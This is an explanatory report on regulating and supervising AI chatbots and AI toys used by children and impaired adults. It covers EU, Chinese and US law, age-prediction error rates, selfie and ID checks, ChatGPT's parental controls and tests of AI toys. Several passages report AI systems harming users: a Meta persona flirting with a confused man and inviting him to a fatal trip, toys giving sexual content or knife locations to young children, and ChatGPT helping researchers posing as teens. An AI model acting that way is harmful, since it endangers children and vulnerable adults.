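MediaLaws criticises the regulation for mentioning AI, mental health and safety by design only in the recitals, which do not bind manufacturers as articles do. The criticism is fair, but Article 5, which is binding, prohibits toys that present a risk to users' health or safety when children play with them in a foreseeable way. Authorities can therefore act against a dangerous toy even if it meets every specific requirement. A recital also says that the safety assessment should take mental health into account where appropriate, which supports reading "health" broadly.

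The regulation refers to supervision in two places. A toy's risk assessment must consider the abilities of the children and, where appropriate, of the people supervising them. Where safe use requires it, the manufacturer must print a warning that children should use the toy only under adult supervision.

Such a warning makes sense for a chemistry set, which a child uses for an hour at a table, but a child takes a talking bear to bed. If the manufacturer assumes in its safety case that an adult hears every conversation, it has misjudged what supervisors can do, and the requirement to consider their abilities gives an authority grounds to object. The warning itself does not require the parent to do anything or the manufacturer to provide a monitoring tool.

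### Rules for every AI provider in the EU

Some of the AI Act still applies to chatbots outside the high-risk category. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or particular social or economic situation. The ban applies to a system if its objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

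Meta's "Big sis Billie" shows how the ban might work, although the Act did not protect Thongbue Wongbandue, who lived in New Jersey. The chatbot's invitation changed his behaviour, and the harm was fatal. The word "exploits" would be difficult to apply. Meta could say that the persona flirted with everybody in the same way and took no advantage of his condition. A regulator could answer that the effect on him is enough, particularly after he had told the chatbot that he was confused.

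The ban prohibits a result and leaves the provider to find a way of avoiding it, without requiring a human supervisor or a monitoring tool. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the duty of care discussed earlier.

Article 50 adds a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception suits people with dementia poorly, because what is obvious to such a person may not be obvious to them. Under the Act's recitals, providers should consider the needs of people made vulnerable by age or disability, but only where the system is meant for them too.

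The Commission's AI Office will handle most enforcement of these rules against the largest chatbots. The Omnibus gives it sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. That suits a product like ChatGPT, which a national authority would struggle to investigate alone.

### Companion services in China

China has gone further than the EU in requiring companies to involve families. Five Chinese government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering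 and study tools that involve no such interaction. The rules seem unlikely to reach companies based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

Under the measures, providers may not offer any minor a virtual partner or virtual relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14. They must also have a minor mode with time limits and reminders of the real world. Once they identify a user as a minor, however they estimate age, they must switch the user to this mode or take other prescribed steps. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

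Most of these rules require only that tools exist. The exception is consent, which a guardian must give before the child can start. After consenting, the guardian doesn't have to look at the summaries again.

Providers must respond when a user of any age is in danger. If a user's emotions become extreme, the provider must promptly generate calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If a user clearly shows signs of self-harm or suicide, or is facing or has suffered a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers therefore have to ask for such a contact when users register.

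Including financial loss makes this duty more useful to older people, who may be in more danger from fraud than from despair. But it would probably not have required anyone to alert Linda Wongbandue, because her husband had not threatened to hurt himself and his trip to New York was not a financial loss. Adam Raine's alleged statements about suicide would have fitted the duty much better, if the regulator treated ChatGPT as offering continuing emotional interaction.

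The government had proposed stricter oversight in a draft of December 2025, which CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes in detail. The main differences are:

| Issue | Draft of December 2025 | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| User states an intention to die by suicide | A human operator takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
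| Who must supply a contact | Minors and older users | All users |
| Guardian's consent | All minors, for emotional companionship | Children under 14, with virtual partners and relatives off limits to all minors |
| Safety alerts to guardians | In real time | No mention of real time |
| Imitating an older user's relatives or acquaintances | Prohibited | No specific prohibition |

The most important change is that China's final measures no longer require a human to take over the conversation in an emergency. Under the draft, a trained person would have read the conversation and answered the user directly. The final text still requires the company to act, but software could detect the danger, offer help and message the user's mother without any employee seeing it. Providers must have content-management staff suited to the size and type of service, but the measures do not say that those staff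 must handle emergencies.

There are practical reasons for dropping the takeover rule. A service with millions of users would need trained staff at every hour, and an employee who joins a conversation without warning may frighten a person who thought it was private. But the final rule relies heavily on the contact, so it will not help a teenager whose father is the reason for her distress, or a widower who gave the number of a friend who has since died.

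The section on older users also became weaker. The draft would have required providers to guide older users to name an emergency contact, and to notify that contact of any danger to life, health or property. The general duty now covers much of this. The remaining duties specific to older people are to give clearer guidance, display risk warnings prominently, and promptly answer their questions and requests for help. That last duty might require staff, though a company could try to meet it with another chatbot. The final text does not give an older person's family the summaries or controls available to a child's guardian, which at least avoids treating all older people as incapable.

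The service must also stop promptly when a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and it may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This requirement is closer to Article 14's stop function than anything the EU requires of an ordinary chatbot.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation endangers life or health and causes harm, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins. Large companies have more to fear from regulators' power to suspend new registrations or shut down the service. Providers must also submit a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover how they identify and handle emergencies.

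The early response suggests that companies take the rules seriously. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, China's two largest AI platforms closed their customised personas on the day the measures took effect, with ten days' notice. But closing a service is a way to avoid supervising it, and millions of people had formed relationships with those personas. For the services that remain, identifying children may be the weak point. According to a critical commentary on the measures, Huanqiu's *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务*, existing modes for minors were often a formality because apps did not insist on verifying identity, and teenagers could easily get around them.

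### Chatbot operators and therapists in the United States

American states have mostly required disclosures and crisis referrals. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to people in the state. According to CTILS's summary of the main duties, the operator must state clearly that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging sexual conduct.

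The operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. From July 2027, the operator must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. People injured by a violation can sue, which probably gives companies more reason to comply than the reporting does.

SB 243 requires tools and written procedures, but it does not require employees to read conversations or parents to be told about them. A referral reaches only the person in danger, as did the advice to seek help that OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Adam Raine. China's duty to contact someone else addresses that weakness but intrudes more on privacy.

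New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. They must also tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a human. These too are duties that software can carry out. The state added another chatbot law in October 2026.

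Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, is the clearest example of a law that requires a human to act. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals. A therapist may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or communicate with clients therapeutically. If AI drafts a treatment plan, the therapist must review and approve it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

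This is approval before action, by someone who is trained to judge the output and could lose their licence. It avoids several problems that make oversight hard in families, because the therapist knows the patient, has time set aside for the work and is answerable for the result. Approval fatigue could still set in after many acceptable plans, and the law cannot ensure that the therapist reads each one carefully.

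The law has limited reach at home because it governs people and companies that provide or offer therapy. A company that presents its chatbot as a friend or a study aid, and is careful never to call it therapy, may avoid the law even if users talk to the chatbot almost entirely about their depression. A lonely teenager may then rely on the chatbot with no licensed professional involved.

Congress is also considering a bill called the CHATBOT Act, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has criticised. The bill is not yet law, so an American family's protection still depends largely on the state it lives in.

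## Identifying the users who need supervision

Many legal duties towards children begin only when a company knows, or has concluded, that a user is a child. Parental controls and alerts also depend on the company identifying which users are children. Companies can check age in several ways, but most of them work badly for users close to 18. No comparable check exists for adults with impaired judgement.

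### Stated age

The simplest method is for the company to ask users their age at sign-up and assign each account to a category based on the answer. ChatGPT users who give an age from 13 to 17 get a stricter default version, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI's terms exclude children under 13.

Asking users their age is free, requires no documents and works when they answer honestly, but it fails when a child lies. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19, and ChatGPT never required proof of age. A ten-year-old can get the adult product by claiming to be 19. Claiming to be 13 at least gives the child the teen settings, although the testers could find no difference between ChatGPT's treatment of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

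### Age prediction

Age prediction is meant to identify children who lie about their age. A model estimates from behaviour and account data whether the user is under 18. When OpenAI introduced its system in January 2026, the inputs included the account's age, the times of day when the user was active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists general topics of conversation.

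The system classifies each user as under 18 or adult, and the classification can change as the user keeps using the account. OpenAI says it defaults to the under-18 experience when it is not confident about someone's age or has too little information. An adult moved to that experience keeps their account, receives an email and can appeal by verifying their age.

OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rates. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the system had classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder reported this rate alongside a figure of roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Twelve per cent of them would be 12 million, but fewer should be left without protection, since minors who state their real age get the teen settings anyway. No equivalent figure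 has emerged for adults misclassified as minors, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults were stuck in the teen version.

In the most recent independent test of ChatGPT, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, both during and after school hours. The testers wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents to drive them places. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI moved none of the accounts to the teen version.

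A few accounts cannot establish an error rate, and a model that relies on patterns of use may need more than a week to predict a user's age. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of defaulting to the safer experience when age is uncertain. When a user writes that she is 13, there is little need to predict her age, and OpenAI could apply the teen settings until she verifies it. Currently, a parent who sees ChatGPT address a daughter as a 13-year-old may wrongly conclude that the protections are on.

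### What the error rates mean for users

An age predictor can sound accurate and still make many mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, and its predictor catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

The predictor correctly flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and misses the other 10,000. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 900,000 adults, which is 45,000 people. Although the error rate for adults is low, they make up one third of the 135,000 people flagged because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

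The company can change these numbers without improving the predictor. A predictor of this kind typically produces a score for how likely the user is to be a minor, and the company chooses the score above which it flags an account. Lowering that threshold flags more minors but also more adults. The first and last rows below also use invented rates. The high threshold flags 70% of minors and 1% of adults, and the low one flags 97% of minors and 15% of adults.

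| Threshold for flagging | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70,000 | 30,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Middle | 90,000 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| Low | 97,000 | 3,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Each further cut in the threshold wrongly flags more adults per extra minor caught. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one wrongly flags about two extra adults for each extra minor, and moving from the middle to the low one wrongly flags about 13. OpenAI's policy for uncertain cases pushes it towards the low end, which is defensible if wrongly flagged adults can correct the error on appeal within a few minutes.

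### Face and document checks

Adults who appeal verify their age through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. Some adults object to proving their age to a chatbot company's contractor. When OpenAI announced the ID checks, it called them "a privacy compromise for adults", though one it thought worthwhile (404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*).

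Software can estimate a user's age from a selfie. An Australian evaluation tested Persona's software between April and June 2025, using photographs of people whose real ages the testers knew. When the pass mark was an estimated age of 18, 53% of the 17-year-olds passed as adults, as did 34% of the 16-year-olds and 10% of the 15-year-olds (Age Assurance Technology Trial, *Age Estimation Test Report*, 2025). The software also turned away 26% of the 18-year-olds and 37% of the 19-year-olds, but none of the 121 people aged 25 or over.

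These figures are for the software without a buffer, which is a margin between the legal age and the estimated age needed to pass. The Age Assurance Technology Trial concluded that reliable age checks need a buffer of at least two to three years. For example, a service might accept a selfie only from people who look 21 or older and ask everybody else for ID. In Persona's figures for a much larger buffer, with the pass mark at 25, no under-18s got through, but about 98% of those aged 18 to 20 were also rejected and would have to show ID.

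How often minors pass ChatGPT's appeal depends on OpenAI's buffer, which the Australian test did not examine. In the invented example, if 10,000 of the minors caught were 17 and all of them appealed by selfie with no buffer, about 5,300 would pass, raising the number of unprotected minors from 10,000 to 15,300. Those who passed would probably stay unprotected, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after verification.

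Error rates also varied with skin tone. At the age threshold of 18, 23% of minors with the darkest skin tones passed as adults, compared with 14% of those with the lightest. Adults with the lightest skin were more likely to be turned away. In one case, according to Persona, the software estimated that a 15-year-old Indigenous participant was 62.

A passport is much better evidence of a date of birth, and Persona compares its photo with a selfie to catch borrowed documents. But some adults have no ID or will not upload it, so they have to accept the teen version or use another chatbot.

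Few children seem to get round age checks. In a British survey by the regulator Ofcom, 5% said they had done so and 16% thought they could (PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*). Some children will not have admitted it, and the survey covered popular online services in general. With ChatGPT, a child who gives a false age at sign-up may never face an age check.

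### Signals from phones and app stores

A phone or app store can pass a user's age range to every app on the device. The range usually comes from a date of birth that someone entered when setting up the phone or store account. Sharing the range means that parents don't have to set up each app separately and developers don't have to see a passport.

The signal's weakness is that one wrong date of birth produces the wrong result in every app. If a boy inherits his mother's old phone, still logged in to her account, every app will treat him as an adult. The signal also does nothing when he opens a chatbot's website on a friend's laptop. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part G*, on parental controls, recommends treating signals from such controls as supplementary indicators, not as verified age data. That seems right for any age that nobody has checked. A signal that a user is a child is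 a good reason to switch protections on, since few adults would pretend to be 12, but a signal that the user is an adult deserves less trust.

### A parent's declaration

A parent knows a child's exact age, while age-prediction systems can only estimate it. The parent declares the age, and the company creates a child's account or records permission. But the company then has to establish that the person making the declaration is an adult with authority over the child. A 15-year-old with a second email address can pose as his own mother. Some parents also overstate a child's age so that the child can use a product. According to the Age Assurance Technology Trial, parental consent relies on a responsible adult's word and does not try to determine age.

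ChatGPT makes little use of what parents know about their children. OpenAI requires users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the Youth AI Safety Institute found that it does not check for permission at sign-up. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, only the teenager can verify their age, not a parent. A mother who discovers that her 13-year-old son is registered as a 19-year-old has to persuade him to correct it.

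OpenAI could let her report the account and then ask its owner for proof of age. Some reports would be malicious, such as one from an angry former partner, but an adult could reverse the result by proving their age with a document. An adult reported for impaired judgement would find it much harder to disprove the claim.

### Impairment in adults

Age is a fact that most people can prove with a document, but cognitive impairment is a matter of degree. It can vary from day to day and affects some decisions more than others. A woman with early dementia may be able to choose a film with a chatbot's help but unable to judge its advice about her savings.

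**Self-nomination** respects the user most. Adults can already choose additional safety settings in ChatGPT, and a man with a recent diagnosis could use settings like these to prepare for a time when his judgement is worse. He could also name the person he wants to help him. However, impairment can take away a person's awareness of being impaired, so people who wait until they need help might never ask for it.

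**A carer's declaration** can identify users who do not ask for supervision themselves. A wife who has seen her husband get lost in his own neighbourhood has better evidence than any company. But relatives can be mistaken or want control of someone's money, and the wife may have no legal authority over her husband. A power of attorney would show that he chose her to act for him, but not necessarily that he can no longer decide for himself, because people usually sign such documents while they are well. A company could reasonably respond by offering the user extra protection and telling him who asked for it, but it would need more evidence to impose that protection.

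**Clinical assessment** provides better evidence, from someone with less to gain, but it is slow. Thongbue Wongbandue died before the dementia screening his wife had booked. A typical screening test checks abilities such as memory and attention, so a clinician would still have to judge whether the patient can recognise a chatbot's false claims. The result could be out of date within months. Sending it to a chatbot company would also disclose medical information. A clinic could limit this by confirming only that the patient wants a particular protection, much as Persona can confirm a person's age without passing on their passport.

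**Inference from conversation** is the only one of these methods that needs no action from the user, a relative or a doctor. A company could look for repeated questions, trouble finding words or confusion about the date. Over several months it might notice a decline before the family did, which is an advantage for someone who lives alone.

But the signs have many other causes. People repeat themselves when they are tired or drunk, or when the chatbot gave a poor answer the first time. Someone writing in a second language may search for words, and a voice assistant can garble a clear sentence. A daughter asking about her father's confusion may use the same words as a person describing their own.

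Low prevalence makes the problem worse. Suppose that 2% of a million adult users have a serious impairment and that, as in the earlier example, a predictor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would find 18,000 of the 20,000 people with an impairment and wrongly flag 49,000 others, so nearly three quarters of the people it flagged would have no serious impairment. There is little reason to think that a real predictor would do this well, and the people it wrongly flagged would have no document like a passport to support an appeal.

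Inferring dementia from private conversations is also more intrusive than guessing someone's age, because the company would be making something close to a medical diagnosis, possibly before the person or their doctor suspected anything. If the inference leaked, an insurer or a swindler could obtain it. Even if it were correct, this could be a cruel way for someone to learn that they may have dementia.

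A company can respond to what a user says without guessing at a diagnosis. What Wongbandue told Meta's chatbot justified a truthful answer and an end to the flirting, whatever the cause of his confusion. Meta could have done both without labeling his account as belonging to a person with dementia.

### Shared devices

All these methods apply their result to an account or a device, but a household may share one account. Consider a mother who uses ChatGPT for work and lets her ten-year-old son use the same account after school. Age prediction has to assign the account to one category based on a mixture of her work and his homework. If it classes the account as adult, her son gets no protection. If it classes the account as under 18, she loses adult features and takes a selfie to get them back. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so her son gets the adult version from then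 on, even though the check was right about the mother's age and every step worked as OpenAI intended.

Similar problems arise when an impaired adult shares an account. If a couple share a tablet, protections meant for an impaired husband also restrict his wife. Anyone who reads the record may miss his confused questions among her sensible ones, or among messages that a carer types for him.

Separate profiles are the obvious way to identify who is using a shared device, but they only work if people switch between them, and a tired parent may hand over the phone without doing so. Smart speakers and toys often have no log-in at all. A speaker could try to recognise each person by voice, but this would mean collecting voice data from the whole family and from visitors, and the speaker would have trouble telling a 17-year-old from an adult.

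A shared family device is safer if it starts with settings suited to its most vulnerable regular user and lets other adults unlock more with a code or fingerprint. The unlocked session should end automatically after a short time, since the next person to pick up the device may be a child. Adults will find this annoying, and some will turn it off, but the arrangement avoids treating one adult's selfie as proof of who is using the device a month later.

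## What parents can see and control

Once a company has identified a user as a child, it can apply stricter settings itself, give a parent some control, or do both. OpenAI does both. ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17, has protections that do not depend on a parent. According to OpenAI, these include limits on content about self-harm, eating disorders and sex; reminders to take a break; and a rule that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. To change settings or receive safety notifications, a parent needs to link their own account to the child's.

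### Linking accounts in ChatGPT

A parent links their ChatGPT account to a teenager's by opening the parental controls in settings, entering the teenager's phone number or email address and sending an invitation, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. The controls don't take effect until the teenager accepts. The teenager can also send the invitation. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent at a time, so separated parents have to agree which of them will manage the settings and receive the notifications.

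After that, she can change these settings on his account and he cannot:

| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds safeguards against graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals | On |
| Saved memories | Lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about him to personalise replies | On in most places |
| Voice mode | Lets him talk to ChatGPT aloud | On |
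| Image generation | Lets him create and edit images | On |
| Cloud browser | Lets ChatGPT visit public websites while carrying out tasks for him | On |
| Improve the model | Lets OpenAI use his conversations to improve its models | On |
| Study hours | Opens most new chats in study mode at set times | Off |
| Quiet hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Off |

Linking a parent's ChatGPT account to a child's adds the content safeguards and turns on safety notifications, but it does little to limit use. The child can still use the other features, and can use ChatGPT at any hour, unless the parent also changes the settings.

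Quiet hours lock a teenager out of ChatGPT, while study hours still allow its use but have it ask guiding questions instead of simply giving the answer. Some changes to settings may affect only new conversations, so a parent worried about one that has gone on for weeks cannot assume a new setting will affect it. Parents can also manage access to group chats, according to Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

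A parent cannot read the teenager's conversations or watch what the teenager is doing. Safety notifications briefly describe a serious concern without quoting the chat, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript even after a notification. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, linking accounts gives a parent some causal power but very little epistemic access. For example, a parent can turn off voice mode in a few seconds but cannot tell from the controls whether voice mode is the problem.

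Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings or receive safety notifications. The parent can regain this access only by persuading the teenager to link the accounts again. The built-in teen protections should remain, because they depend on the user's age rather than the link.

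It is harder for parents to notice that a teen has opened a second account than that the teen has unlinked the first, because the first account stays linked and OpenAI has no unlinking to report to them. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* (2026) calls an unlinked account the simplest loophole. Age prediction may still place that account in the teen version, but quiet hours and parental notifications will not apply to it.

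The link also ends when OpenAI concludes that the user is 18, and the parent and teen both receive a message. This makes an error in the age check more serious. If a selfie check wrongly passes a 16-year-old as an adult, he loses the teen protections and his mother loses her controls on the same day.

### From limits to full transcripts

Some products let parents set limits but show them almost nothing of what their child does. Others show a summary, and a few show full transcripts. ChatGPT is close to the first group.

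Google, Meta and Character.AI announced different tools for parents in 2025. Google opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through Family Link, its parental-control service, where a parent can switch Gemini off. Meta said it would let parents block its AI characters, individually or all at once, and see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, began offering parents a weekly email showing how long a teenager spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they talked about.

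Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Meta may also have to strengthen parental controls on Instagram and Facebook under a proposed settlement with 52 attorneys general. The settlement still needed court approval when Psychiatric Times (2026) reported it in August.

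AI toys vary widely in what they let parents see. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports PIRG's first tests of AI toys. It found that Curio's Grok, a talking rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name, gave parents full transcripts in real time. FoloToy advertised a dashboard for monitoring a child's experience with its teddy bear Kumma, but it gave parents no information about use.

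| Product | What a parent can limit | What a parent can see |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma bear (tested 2025) | Nothing that had a clear effect | Nothing |
| ChatGPT (late 2026) | Hours, features and some content | Notifications of some serious concerns |
| Character.AI (2025 design) | Nothing through the weekly email | Time spent and characters used |
| Miko 3 robot (tested 2025) | Up to 15 words or phrases, and particular apps | Time spent and types of activity |
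| Meta's AI characters (2025 plan) | Some or all characters | Topics discussed |
| Curio's Grok (tested 2025) | The toy's personality and interests, through written instructions | Full transcripts |

Few parents would read everything a talkative child says to a toy. A list of topics takes only a minute to read, but an entry like "school" could refer to fractions or bullying. At least for small children, the most useful design would probably be a short summary that lets a parent open the passage behind a worrying entry. Teenagers have a stronger claim to privacy.

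### Toys and younger children

Children too young for a ChatGPT account may still talk to a similar model through a toy. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes a campaigners' letter which said that one plush bunny, sold for ages 3 and up, could connect to ChatGPT. Supervision at that age depends on an adult in the room, a companion app on the parent's phone, or a record of the conversation to read afterwards.

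PIRG bought four toys for the 2025 tests, but one barely worked, so the detailed findings cover Kumma, Grok and Miko 3. The researchers set the user's age to 5 on the two toys that allowed it. They asked about dangerous household objects, drugs, violence and sex, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour if the toy could sustain them. All three usually avoided mature topics early in a conversation. In longer conversations, Kumma, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o, discussed sex in graphic detail and introduced ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

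This matters for parents who try out a toy before giving it to their child. In a five-minute trial of Kumma, they would have seen its better behaviour.

The companion apps were unreliable too. The researchers used Miko 3 for over an hour in one week, but its app showed 19 minutes. Miko advertised screen-time limits as part of a $14.99 monthly subscription. The researchers subscribed and set a daily limit of 30 minutes with a break every 15, but the robot carried on past the limit and never suggested a break. The limit covered only the children's area of the phone app. None of the toys could alert parents when a conversation became worrying or let them switch the toy off remotely.

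PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, with mixed results. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, which its maker markets for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first year. GoLabs' AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. The filters on the Bunny and the Panda became less reliable as conversations went on.

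A third toy, Ropet's robotic pet, took photographs of a researcher while in Minor Mode, which Ropet says prevents new photographs. Like Miko's time limit, this control did not work as the company described. Parents could discover either fault only by testing the setting, and few would, because most people assume that settings work.

Seven toys are a small part of the market. Campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site alone. On 23 November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of them and introducing strict checks for new ones. When shops refuse to stock bad toys, they also protect children whose parents would never have opened the companion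 app.

PIRG's tests show what a toy can say to an adult who is looking for faults. To see how small children behave with one, researchers at Cambridge filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio, at children's centres in London. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help conversation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. For the wider project, on children up to age five, the researchers also surveyed early-years staff and held discussions with them and with 19 leaders of children's charities.

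Children hugged and kissed the AI toy Gabbo and told it they loved it, but it often misunderstood them. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard, replied that it was "a happy little bot" and suggested they keep having fun. It also handled pretend play badly, and several children became visibly frustrated when it did not seem to be listening. The researchers kept the group small, with 14 children from disadvantaged areas, so that they could watch closely. The study cannot show how common any of this is or whether it does lasting harm.

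They recommend keeping AI toys in shared rooms and playing with the child. An adult who is present can comfort a sad three-year-old immediately and hears what the child really said. A parent who reads the transcript in the evening could miss the word "sad", because a transcript that relies on the toy's speech recognition could repeat its mistake. But Gabbo sometimes mistook parents' voices for the child's, so joining in may confuse the toy, and no parent can sit beside it all day.

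Common Sense Media (2026) advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 or under, and to take extreme care with those aged 6 to 12. That seems right for the youngest children. A toy that needs an adult in the room throughout loses much of its appeal to a busy family, and the apps that are supposed to replace the adult also carry risks. Some of them track users and collect personal data, according to Amir (2026).

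Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, keeps a history of requests that the account holder can review in its app. On a shared kitchen speaker, a child's questions may be scattered among everyone else's timers and shopping lists, so a parent will usually learn more by listening nearby than by reading the history.

### A request to download an "AI friend"

Parents can also supervise which apps their children install. In *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on* (2026), Chelsea Redeker, a mother of two in Virginia, recounts turning on every restriction on her children's iPads, including one that required her approval for each new app. Her daughter, then about 7, was playing a marble game when an advertisement appeared for an app that offered to be her friend. When she tapped to download it, the iPad sent a request to her mother's phone.

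The request worked as it should. It kept the app off the tablet, and Redeker learned of her daughter's interest when a conversation could do the most good. The girl said she could talk to the app about her day when her mother wasn't around, although Redeker was at home full time. Redeker told her that the "friend" was a computer with no feelings, made to keep her talking, and the girl thought this was unfair.

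But Redeker had approved the marble game without knowing what it would advertise, and by the time she received the request, the advertisement had already persuaded her daughter. The tablet also sends only one request, so a parent who thought the app was a harmless game could have approved it in a second and heard nothing more.

Redeker put the tablets in a closet, and the tantrums stopped after about a week. She is not a typical parent, as she has since founded a website that advises parents on technology, but even she found the controls too much work to maintain.

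### How many families use the controls

Little public data exists on how many parents link their ChatGPT account to their child's, so the best guide is social media, where similar controls have been available for longer. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 (2%) of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users had linked their accounts to a parent's.

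Tools that teenagers have to switch on themselves do no better. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), a study of company documents and risk assessments from Meta and TikTok, found that Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional reminders to take a break. The study also found that new screen-time tools had cut use by no more than 5%.

A somewhat larger share of families could link accounts on ChatGPT than on Snapchat, since reports of deaths have made parents more anxious about chatbots than they were about photo messages. But both parent and teenager must agree to link, and the teenagers most likely to refuse may include those with the most to hide. Even if a fifth of families linked their accounts, the controls would miss four teenagers in five.

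### Whether the controls work

Independent tests have mostly found ChatGPT's protections unreliable, but several of those tests predate ChatGPT for Teens. According to Malwarebytes, testers from the Family Online Safety Institute concluded in November 2025 that the account protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content". The same month, Common Sense Media found that warnings to parents arrived a day or more late, or not at all.

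Other researchers have tested what ChatGPT tells a child, which matters to parents because they cannot read the conversations. In 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and got advice on getting drunk and hiding an eating disorder, Fortune (2026) reported. In another test, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and ChatGPT offered help 61% of the time, according to Malwarebytes. OpenAI has changed the model and the protections since 2025, so these results show a need for new tests more than they show how the current product behaves. In a more recent test by the Youth AI Safety Institute, however, OpenAI left accounts in the adult version even after their users said they were 13.

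The Cybersafety Research Center examined 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube and found that 51 (59%) either did not work as described or were difficult to use, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The rate for ChatGPT's controls may differ, but this finding and the faults in Miko's and Ropet's toys suggest that parents should not take a company's description of a control as evidence that it works.

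### Restriction or conversation

Even a control that works perfectly might not reduce harm. The most discussed evidence is Project MYST, an unpublished study by Meta and the University of Chicago that came to light in American court cases in 2026. It followed about 1,000 teenagers and their parents during the 2023–24 school year. It found no link between parents' monitoring and teenagers' ability to regulate their social media use, according to New Mexico testimony reported in the Albuquerque Journal's *Meta study*. The American Bazaar, covering the Los Angeles trial, described the finding as also applying to time limits and restricted access.

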